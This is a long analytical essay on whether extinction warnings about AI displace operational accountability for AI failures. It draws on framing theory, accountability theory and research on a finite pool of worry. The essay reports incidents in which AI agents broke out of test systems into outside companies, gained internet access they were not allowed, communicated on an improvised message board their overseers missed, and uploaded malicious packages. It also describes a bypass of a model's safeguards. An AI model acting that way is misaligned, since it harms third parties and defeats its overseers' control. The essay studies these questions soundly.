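# Does Catastrophic-Risk Framing Crowd Out Operational Accountability for AI Failures?

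## Extinction warnings, operational lapses and accountability

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some observers described the breach as a warning of catastrophe and others as a security failure at OpenAI. Kahn and Forlini (2026) quoted both views in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called the breach "a clear warning shot" about AI that acts against its users' wishes. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, strongly suspected "a control failure in OpenAI's red teaming lab", where staff probe models for dangerous abilities, and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

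Some critics believe that descriptions like Wallich's displace descriptions like Williams's. They think that the more the public hears about extinction, the less it asks who missed an alert, who isolated a test system badly or why the victims heard so late. This is a causal claim, and several of its terms need to be defined before anyone can test it.

### Frames, harms and lapses

Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. A frame can do some or all of the following: define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's clearest example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200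 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as resulting in 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. The phrase "OpenAI's rogue hacking incident", from Fortune's headline, is a borderline case. It contains no remedy and hardly any argument, but "OpenAI's" points to a company as the cause and "rogue" points to the machine.

Catastrophic-risk framing presents AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports a clear example. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal, is harder to classify because it warns of engineered pandemics and losing meaningful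 control over AI, but lists disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations in the same passage. Counting it as catastrophic-risk framing makes such framing appear more common in public debate and more closely tied to everyday concerns.

Those everyday concerns are called present harms, meaning harms from AI that are already occurring, such as discrimination, misinformation, job loss and injury to users. A hiring program that turns down qualified applicants because of their sex is a clear case. A less clear case arose in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had reached RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. According to Futrelle, the researchers who uncovered the episode said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted that the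 actions were "benign". The event has already happened, but the two sides dispute whether it harmed anyone.

An operational lapse is a specific, avoidable failure in how an organisation builds, tests, monitors, deploys or reports on an AI system. The Hugging Face breach is an example. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. Over a month later, on 5 July, company leaders handled a related security incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to those leaders.

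The word "avoidable" makes that definition difficult to apply. In June 2026 Amazon found a way around the safeguards that kept Anthropic's model Fable from helping with cyberattacks, and the US government restricted the model until Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, which took two weeks. The speed of the repair suggests that the company could have done the work earlier, but it does not show that anyone could have foreseen the particular trick. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether this was a lapse.

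A lapse can also be evidence of catastrophic risk. Kahn and Forlini noted that for years people dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. A company's failure to contain a model provides an actual example and suggests that the company may also fail to contain a stronger one. OpenAI drew that conclusion itself and called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers whom OpenAI brought in to investigate, went further. Compared with earlier hacks, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted that the next warning would be as clear, partly because AI companies "could paper over these problems", so her warning about catastrophe included a concern about accountability.

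The cause of a lapse determines how relevant it is to catastrophic risk. A badly configured server mostly reflects the practices of the company that configured it, but a model that gets past competent defences is evidence about the technology itself, and so concerns every company building something similar. Most real incidents probably involve some of each, so many news stories will belong under both "catastrophe" and "lapse".

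### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. People often use "accountable" more loosely, as a compliment for organisations that seem open, fair and responsive, but Bovens found that sense too loose for establishing whether an organisation is accountable.

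Some scholars would drop the last condition, the possibility of consequences, and require only reporting and debate. Bovens kept it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even unused ones, distinguishes being held to account from merely volunteering information. The consequences he had in mind include fines, a minister's resignation and a ruined public image. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. The obligation to explain can also be informal or self-imposed, as when an organisation submits to a voluntary audit.

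Operational accountability for AI failures is the duty of an identifiable organisation to explain a lapse to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. An exchange between Anthropic and the US representative Greg Casar partly meets this definition. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Casar sent questions, and in a follow-up letter his office listed those that the company had "failed to fully answer", including whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. Casar could question the company and judge its answers, but he had limited power to impose consequences. A single representative cannot fine a company, though he can publish his letter and propose a law. Casar did both, but his bill was aimed at the whole industry, so it was poorly suited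 to holding one company to account for its answers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 after a run of safety failures, is weaker on the same point. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future laws. Outside evaluators could act as a forum, and Bovens accepts self-imposed duties. But a moral commitment leaves open what happens to a company that the evaluators judge inadequate.

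Accountability in this sense differs from blame, which is a judgement that someone is at fault. Anyone can blame a company without hearing its side, and the public can be angry at a company that nobody with authority has questioned. The two are connected because holding an actor to account includes "assigning causality and responsibility", according to the political scientist Johan Olsen, cited in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. But a forum may also hear the actor's explanation and approve of its conduct, which Bovens observed happens often.

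Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A court that decides on liability is one kind of forum, but a company can settle a claim while explaining very little, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can obtain a full explanation. Liability is also distinct from blame. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* nonetheless expected questions about liability and disclosure standards. That was reasonable, because the law can hold an organisation liable for carelessness as well as for malice.

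Companies most readily offer transparency, the release of information. Bovens considered it a prerequisite for accountability but not a substitute, since information can be public without any particular body examining it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the breach because the investigation was still under way, while a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. The report, published on 26 August, was very detailed. A month later, according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A forum with the power to demand documents could have asked about such warnings in July.

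### Extinction warnings from 2023 to 2026

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, and it is the strongest form of catastrophic-risk framing. The best known dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. It said that countries everywhere should give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as well as other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief text would open up discussion and show how many others shared the concern.

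Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, signed the warning. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. Signatories from well outside the field included the climate scientist Alan Robock and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The company heads' signatures have caused lasting suspicion. Kahn and Forlini noted that many people accuse AI firms of using such warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

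The signatories placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking it above discrimination or misinformation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world already feel, but the one-sentence statement they signed does not mention those harms.

Later appeals went further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable and had public support, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

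Extinction warnings returned to the centre of politics in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X. He wrote that the two companies "are gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hajdari, 2026, *A gamble with our lives*) and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The warning became an entry there, titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the only event was Coxon's resignation.

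Others had given much the same warning before Coxon, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why his spread when so many had not. Part of the reason may be that he could point to actual incidents, the summer's break-ins. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that his words had "jolted awake" some members of Congress. But his warning cannot explain all the activity in Congress, because Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before he resigned.

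On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures and warned that AI could outpace the ability to control it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists mandatory testing and shared incident reporting among their requests. Incident reporting serves accountability, and the leaders requested it in the same appeal that warned about losing control of AI. This is some evidence against the idea that such warnings crowd out accountability, but it does not refute it, because nobody can observe what the leaders would have requested without the talk of catastrophe.

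### Worry, attention, blame and resources

Crowding out occurs when a rise in worry, attention, blame or resources for one matter causes another to receive less than it otherwise would have. What would otherwise have happened is not observed. Coverage of missed alerts could double in a year and still have been crowded out, if it would have tripled without the extinction warnings.

| What might fall | What it is | Where a fall would show |
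|---|---|---|
| Worry | How much a threat troubles people | Survey answers from people who did and did not see a warning |
| Attention | What people notice, read and discuss | News space, online searches, time in debates |
| Blame | Whom people hold at fault, and how strongly | Judgements about a described incident |
| Institutional resources | Staff, money, legal powers, legislative time | Budgets, hiring, statutes |

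A finding about one row is weak evidence about the others. Attention can easily shift without a change in worry. A front page has limited space, so a story about extinction may displace one about a security failure while readers go on worrying about both. Entman cautioned that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks, so a count of headlines is a poor measure of what people fear.

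Extinction warnings may even increase blame. Coxon's thread was about as strong a warning as anyone has issued, and it said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." A reader he convinced might well blame the two companies more than before, while another might conclude that everyone is losing control of the technology and blame them less. Both could be equally frightened, so a survey that measured only fear would miss the difference.

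Institutions have their own constraints, which may not follow public concern. Gold's sources believed that only one AI safety bill stood a chance in Congress before 2027, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three senators working on it, described it as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law confined to those threats could use up the available legislative time and leave the reporting of lapses unchanged, even if every senator still cared just as much about missed alerts. Conversely, a regulator with a legal duty to investigate incidents must keep investigating them after newspapers lose interest.

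## The distraction argument, premise by premise

### From the pause letter to the "accountability sink"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Four of that paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The statement traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their complaint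 that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those ideas and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

So the reply objected both that the letter moved the conversation to the wrong subject and that it left out the people doing the harm. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, also said that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind the letter. Mitchell then worked for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into three years later.

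Others soon made the complaint about attention more plainly. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, said they wanted people to "focus our attention on problems of today". The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic that had not ended or a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat.

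The best known version is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It gives two reasons. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The second is that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The title implies that future and present risks compete for attention, but both reasons could be correct even if they didn't.

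*Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) applied the argument to governments. It described a "visibility gap" between the real-world consequences of AI and speculative risks. Researchers had documented discriminatory outputs, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources, but the paper argued that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process had concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe. This claim is better than most in the debate because anyone can check it by comparing a summit's agenda with the research literature. The gap may well be real, but its cause is harder to establish, since without the fear of catastrophe Britain might have held a summit on workers' rights and AI, or no summit at all.

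The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accused AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. His editors repeated the headline's claim in a note above the essay, summarising his central point as being that the companies "are still asking to set the rules". In another essay, quoted at length in *Big Tech & AI* (Belshaw, 2026), Stoller attributed the problem to officials who do not enforce existing laws against the powerful, and allowed that "a level of panic" might be necessary to spur action.

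Two weeks later, Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, called superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", using the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. Houser described two ways a future danger could help people avoid responsibility now. They can argue that the future AI already has a hold over people, as in Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a machine that will target anyone who did not help to create it. Or they can hint that the future has arrived, which is how Houser read OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face breach as a "warning shot". Houser argued that talk about what the technology might decide to do displaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. But in the same essay, Houser called Washington's alarm "good news", because more lawmakers were discussing regulation seriously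 and states and cities were acting.

In 2023, critics mostly said the warnings displaced attention from bias, misinformation and exploited labour. By 2026, they often said the warnings displaced attention from lax security at the same companies whose staff were issuing them. The later version of the argument is harder to defend. An agent that escapes from a test system has much more to do with losing control of AI than a biased hiring program does, so people who fear losing control have an obvious reason to ask how the agent got out.

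### Four premises about attention

Written out in full, the attention version has four premises:

1. Some resource is limited, such as worry, news space, legislative time or investigators' hours.
2. Extinction warnings and the scrutiny of lapses draw on the same resource.
3. The warnings take enough of it to reduce scrutiny below what it would otherwise have been.
4. Less scrutiny means fewer consequences for the organisation responsible.

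The conclusion needs all four, and critics usually state one or two.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) is unusually explicit about scarcity. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, "in the face of increasingly limited resources". Time and energy are obviously limited for one official in one week. The limit is less obvious over a year, because an editor can assign more reporters to AI and a committee can add hearings. The scarcity premise would fail for news if total AI coverage grew after a warning by at least as much as the coverage given to the warning. It may already fail for worry, since survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

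Even if a resource is scarce, catastrophic risk and operational failures may not compete for it. A newspaper's technology desk probably covers both Coxon and missed alerts, but the consumer lawyers in a state attorney general's office do not draft bills on superintelligence. Even at the newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about a phone launch rather than one about an operational failure. If researchers found that coverage of lapses usually held steady while other technology news shrank, that would seriously weaken the second premise.

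An anecdote from one critic points to the same conclusion. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regards chief executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Yet at a meeting Barrett had just attended in suburban New Jersey, constituents asked a member of Congress both about the resources that data centres consume and about self-improving machines taking over the world. One morning's meeting is not much evidence, but these people did not seem to have dropped one subject for the other.

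The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns coverage that nobody wrote. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) claimed that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were "conspicuously absent" from the week or two of coverage around Coxon's resignation. A researcher could begin to check this by counting them. But Bode also believes that commercial pressure has left the American media unable to convey how automation works in a society that corporations dominate. If so, the extinction story probably displaced nothing, because the words would have been missing anyway. A better test would compare coverage of similar lapses in periods with many extinction warnings and periods with few. Equal scrutiny in both would count against the premise.

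As for consequences, Stoller's essay on law enforcement unintentionally undermines the attention argument. Stoller reported that the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, had announced that the Justice Department would strongly disfavor litigation against AI companies. If Blanche holds to that regardless of press coverage, federal prosecutors will do little about a lapse whether or not the public is distracted. More generally, the fourth premise would fail if penalties did not depend on how closely the press and public had examined the lapse.

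Other authorities have been less reluctant. By November 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face breach, and the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana were making their own inquiries, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). That is a lot of official scrutiny for a period when extinction warnings were frequent. The inquiries are not yet a consequence in Bovens's sense, beyond the burden of answering questions, and there might have been more of them had there been fewer warnings.

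### Swoboda and colleagues on the four effects

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the fullest academic treatment of the argument, divides it up differently. It starts with the effects that critics in the media attribute to extinction talk. In the paper's reconstruction, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI. The argument concludes that, through these effects, extinction talk distracts from harms that AI causes today. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper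 does not come from a neutral party.

Swoboda and colleagues accepted that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. Their simpler explanation was that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. Extra money could also pay for work on present problems. This seems right, but it answers only part of Nature's argument that competition between nations weakens the case for regulation.

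Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries because they have power and money. Tobacco and energy companies had plenty of influence while playing down the risks of their products, so companies evidently don't need to talk up a risk to have influence. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they attributed that lobbying to the profit motive.

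Of the replies Swoboda and colleagues make, later events have most weakened the one on corporate framing. Writing in January 2025, they saw limited evidence that companies consistently directed discussion towards future risks. They cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. By September 2026, OpenAI had called its own security breach a warning for the world, and Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of powerful AI. The paper also cited whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues took this as a sign that the company preferred silence about all harms to talk of future ones. But a company can discuss extinction in public while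 discouraging its staff from reporting lapses, which is roughly what the critics of 2026 suspect.

The evidence on legislation came mainly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that politicians could in theory write laws that apply only once AI reaches some future capability, but they saw little sign of this. Companies have asked for something close to it, according to AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. The institute's West observed there that OpenAI's requests for regulation always carry a qualifier, such as "models that exceed a particular threshold", which leaves out everything already on sale. Senator Cruz described the bill with the best prospects in Congress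 in September 2026 as being about biological and nuclear threats.

West's point may also explain a disagreement among people who dislike extinction talk. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which opposes strict AI rules, complains, as Nature does, that existential risk gets most of the attention "while other risks are downplayed". But it expects extinction talk to produce strict rules, whereas Nature expected such talk to weaken the case for rules. Both could be correct if lawmakers respond to extinction warnings with strict rules for future models and leave current products alone.

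Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", partly because Grunewald's indicators showed interest in AI ethics holding steady or growing as extinction talk increased. They did not rule out trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data, which on some accounts would do nothing to prevent extinction.

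They offer good evidence that politicians and companies have not abandoned present harms, but weaker evidence against crowding out. California's deepfake laws show that legislators still had time for the subject, but not how much time they would have had without the catastrophic-risk framing.

### Worries as complements

Many defenders of extinction warnings go further and say that more worry about one AI risk usually brings more worry about others. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the Nature editorial within weeks, objecting to critics who wanted to set existential risk aside in favour of immediate risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, added a practical reason not to choose between the two, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

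The two dangers overlap most clearly in operational lapses. A company that isolates its test systems properly, reads its own alerts and reports incidents promptly is less likely to harm a business like Hugging Face this year and less likely to lose control of a more dangerous system later. A regulator investigating either danger needs much the same documents. The Senate inquiry into OpenAI covers both the hacking and the "existential risk" of AI products, according to the title of its announcement.

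A second reason comes from Swoboda and colleagues, who argued that thinking about extinction draws in other risks as well, because extinction is such a large risk and could come about in so many ways. They also thought a company would be foolish to use extinction as a diversion, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation now. Houser's remark about lawmakers suggests something like this happened in September 2026.

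The third reason is political. Narayanan, who had co-written the reply to the extinction statement, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the advocacy groups that influence policy had been distracted. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and campaigners on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order, despite a general unwillingness to work together. His change of mind carries some weight, though it is not data, because he had publicly argued the opposite and had no obvious reason to give that view up.

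The reply is persuasive for missed alerts and weak containment, but much less so for exploited data workers, since paying them better would do little to keep a powerful model under control. It also matters whether the added worry reaches anyone who can act on it. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, called science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and said they do not show a way to realistic policy. A voter may finish an article about extinction more worried about everything to do with AI but with no idea whom to ask about a missed alert.

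### When the system looks like the actor

In the blame version, extinction warnings lead people to see the AI system as the actor, and people who see it that way hold its maker less responsible. This version does not depend on scarce attention, because the public could follow a breach closely and still misjudge whose fault it was.

Nguyen and colleagues made the most concrete version of this case. They objected to AI companies describing the Hugging Face breach as the work of "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" agents, and to the same language appearing around the official inquiries. They warned that investigators who study the model's behaviour but neglect the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made risk "building the company's defense for it". Barrett similarly argued that Altman and Amodei present themselves as "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone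 else should prevent. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed observers for accepting the industry's account in July. Later reporting indicated that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents.

Grammar may contribute to the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people attribute human qualities to AI. It notes that a verb such as "says" gives its subject the role of an agent, so "ChatGPT says" can suggest an intentional speaker. Such wording might not cause people to see a mind in the machine, the paper adds, but it could strengthen the tendency. The paper proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy towards goals people have set, which would let a writer describe what a model did without implying that it bears moral responsibility.

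Reporters can make the system the actor without mentioning catastrophe, as when a story says a chatbot "lied" to a customer. Warnings of catastrophe can also hold companies responsible, and Coxon's blamed two by name. If wording that makes the system the actor turned out to be just as common in coverage without extinction warnings, the argument's first step would lose most of its support. The remedy would then be to change the verbs and keep the warnings.

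The second step assumes that blaming the machine reduces the blame on the company, but it need not. People who hear that a dog is vicious do not usually excuse an owner who knew this and left the gate open. Similarly, a chief executive who has said publicly that AI could end humanity can hardly plead ignorance when one of the company's models escapes. The critics of May 2023 used this point, arguing that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. If people who read that an agent "went rogue" blamed its maker as much as people who read that the company failed to contain it, that would count against the second step. Several experiments have tested closely related questions.

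### Motive and effect

Much of the writing from 2026 infers the effects of catastrophic-risk framing from who gains by it. Stoller observed that the panic coincided with Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Houser wrote that awe of AI attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies more time to increase revenue before going public. These motives are plausible, but they predict very little because together they fit both a company that hurries to sell shares and one that waits.

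A motive also doesn't establish an effect. An executive might exaggerate the danger and impress investors while every reporter and regulator keeps asking about the missed alert. The company would then have benefited from the warning without distracting anyone. A sincere warning could also distract people. Coxon gave up a job at a company about to go public, which suggests that he meant what he wrote. His thread drew more than 110 million views and a front-page story in The Wall Street Journal. If that story replaced one about weak security at OpenAI, his thread drew attention away from the security problem even if he was sincere.

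Houser quoted the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", which is a way to set motives aside. Anyone who accepts it has to show what effects extinction warnings have, not just list the people who profit from them.

Motives and effects also require different evidence. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with early signatories of the pause letter about why they signed. Such interviews are a sensible way to study motives, as are internal company documents. To study effects, researchers have to compare people, newspapers or legislatures that encountered more warnings with those that encountered fewer. Even if an executive admitted that the warnings were marketing, we still wouldn't know whether anyone had asked fewer questions because of them.

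## Whether worry about one threat lowers worry about another

The distraction argument depends on some resource being limited, and worry is an obvious candidate. If people can worry only so much, an extinction warning that frightens them should leave them less worried about weak security at an AI company. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. Researchers have mostly studied it by asking whether a crisis such as a recession, pandemic or war makes people worry less about climate change.

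### The finite pool of worry

In 1991, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited supply of emotional resources for coping with events, which recovers over time. This would explain why people generally prefer to spread events out. For example, someone who has just lost a job would rather hear about a broken boiler a week later. But Linville and Fischer studied when people want events to happen, not how much they fear threats such as a drought or a government.

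Elke Weber, a psychologist at Columbia University, applied the idea to public fears in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006). She argued that worry moves people to protect themselves, and that global warming does not frighten most of them because they know it from statistics and not from experience. Weber warned that making the danger more vivid could lower concern about other risks, which tends to fall when worry about one risk rises, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Scientists and policymakers should therefore consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind. Critics of extinction warnings make much the same point about AI.

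Weber's main evidence was an exercise that Hansen, Marx and Weber ran with farmers in the Argentine Pampas, reported in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004). The farmers planned a season's crops twice. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. The second time, they also had a forecast of La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that tends to bring the region dry weather. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing in Argentine politics had changed. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

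Those correlations are sizeable, and the questions didn't force a trade-off, because the farmers rated each worry separately. But they gave their ratings while deciding what to plant. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast may reasonably conclude that politics matters less to that decision, without worrying any less about politics. Hansen and colleagues wrote only that the pattern suggested a finite pool of worry. One exercise with members of a farming association is limited evidence for a claim about human emotion in general.

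### Climate concern and the 2008 financial crisis

The same thing seemed to happen on a much larger scale during the financial crisis. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, 2023) recounts the two best-known findings. Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the British public saw climate change as much less severe in 2008 than in 2003, which she attributed to the looming crisis. In the United States, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found that short-term economic concerns, particularly about unemployment, strongly reduced concern about the climate.

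Comparing 2003 with 2008 cannot show whether the British decline began before the crisis. In the United States, Republican politicians were turning against climate legislation. In November 2009, hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which sceptics presented as proof of fraud. Either development could have reduced concern among people whose jobs were safe.

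A recession may also change opinions without using up anyone's capacity for worry. It makes climate policy look more expensive, which gives people a reason to decide that the problem is exaggerated. The decline in concern fits this explanation well, since Whitmarsh described the displaced concern as "expressed through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue". People who had only run out of capacity for worry would presumably still believe that the climate was changing. Doubt looks more like a way to avoid the expense. If that is what happened after 2008, the episode is a poor precedent for AI, because an extinction warning does not give the public a new financial reason to dismiss a missed alert.

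Japan's experience is harder to explain this way. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, researchers there found that people had become more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about both global warming and chemical additives in food. Worrying about additives demands little of people, so a finite pool of worry is a more natural explanation for that part of the result.

### Affect generalisation

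Eight years before Linville and Fischer's proposal, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported an experiment that suggested the opposite. In *Affect generalization and perception risk* (1983), they gave people a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then asked them to estimate how often various misfortunes occur. Reading the report raised estimates for many risks, including divorce and bankruptcy. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of unrelated dangers such as natural hazards, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increases for dangers resembling the one in the story. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky concluded that the story had put readers in a mood, which then affected all their later judgments.

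The resulting theory, affect generalisation, holds that fear of one threat raises the perceived risk of others, which is the opposite of what the finite pool of worry predicts. If the theory is right, people who have just read an article about human extinction will think security failures at AI companies are more common or more dangerous than they thought before reading it.

The experiment is a limited guide to public opinion. Johnson and Tversky measured estimates of frequency, not worry, and they took the estimates soon after people had read the story, when the mood it created may have lasted only a few hours. Later researchers have also changed the theory. Marasco describes worry as passing between related threats through mental associations, whereas in the original experiment relatedness made no difference. If worry spreads through mood, an extinction warning should raise concern about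 floods as much as concern about badly isolated AI test systems, but if it spreads through association, concern about the test systems should rise far more.

### Climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 allowed researchers to compare the two theories because it was a frightening new threat that arrived within weeks, and several teams had already surveyed many people about climate change.

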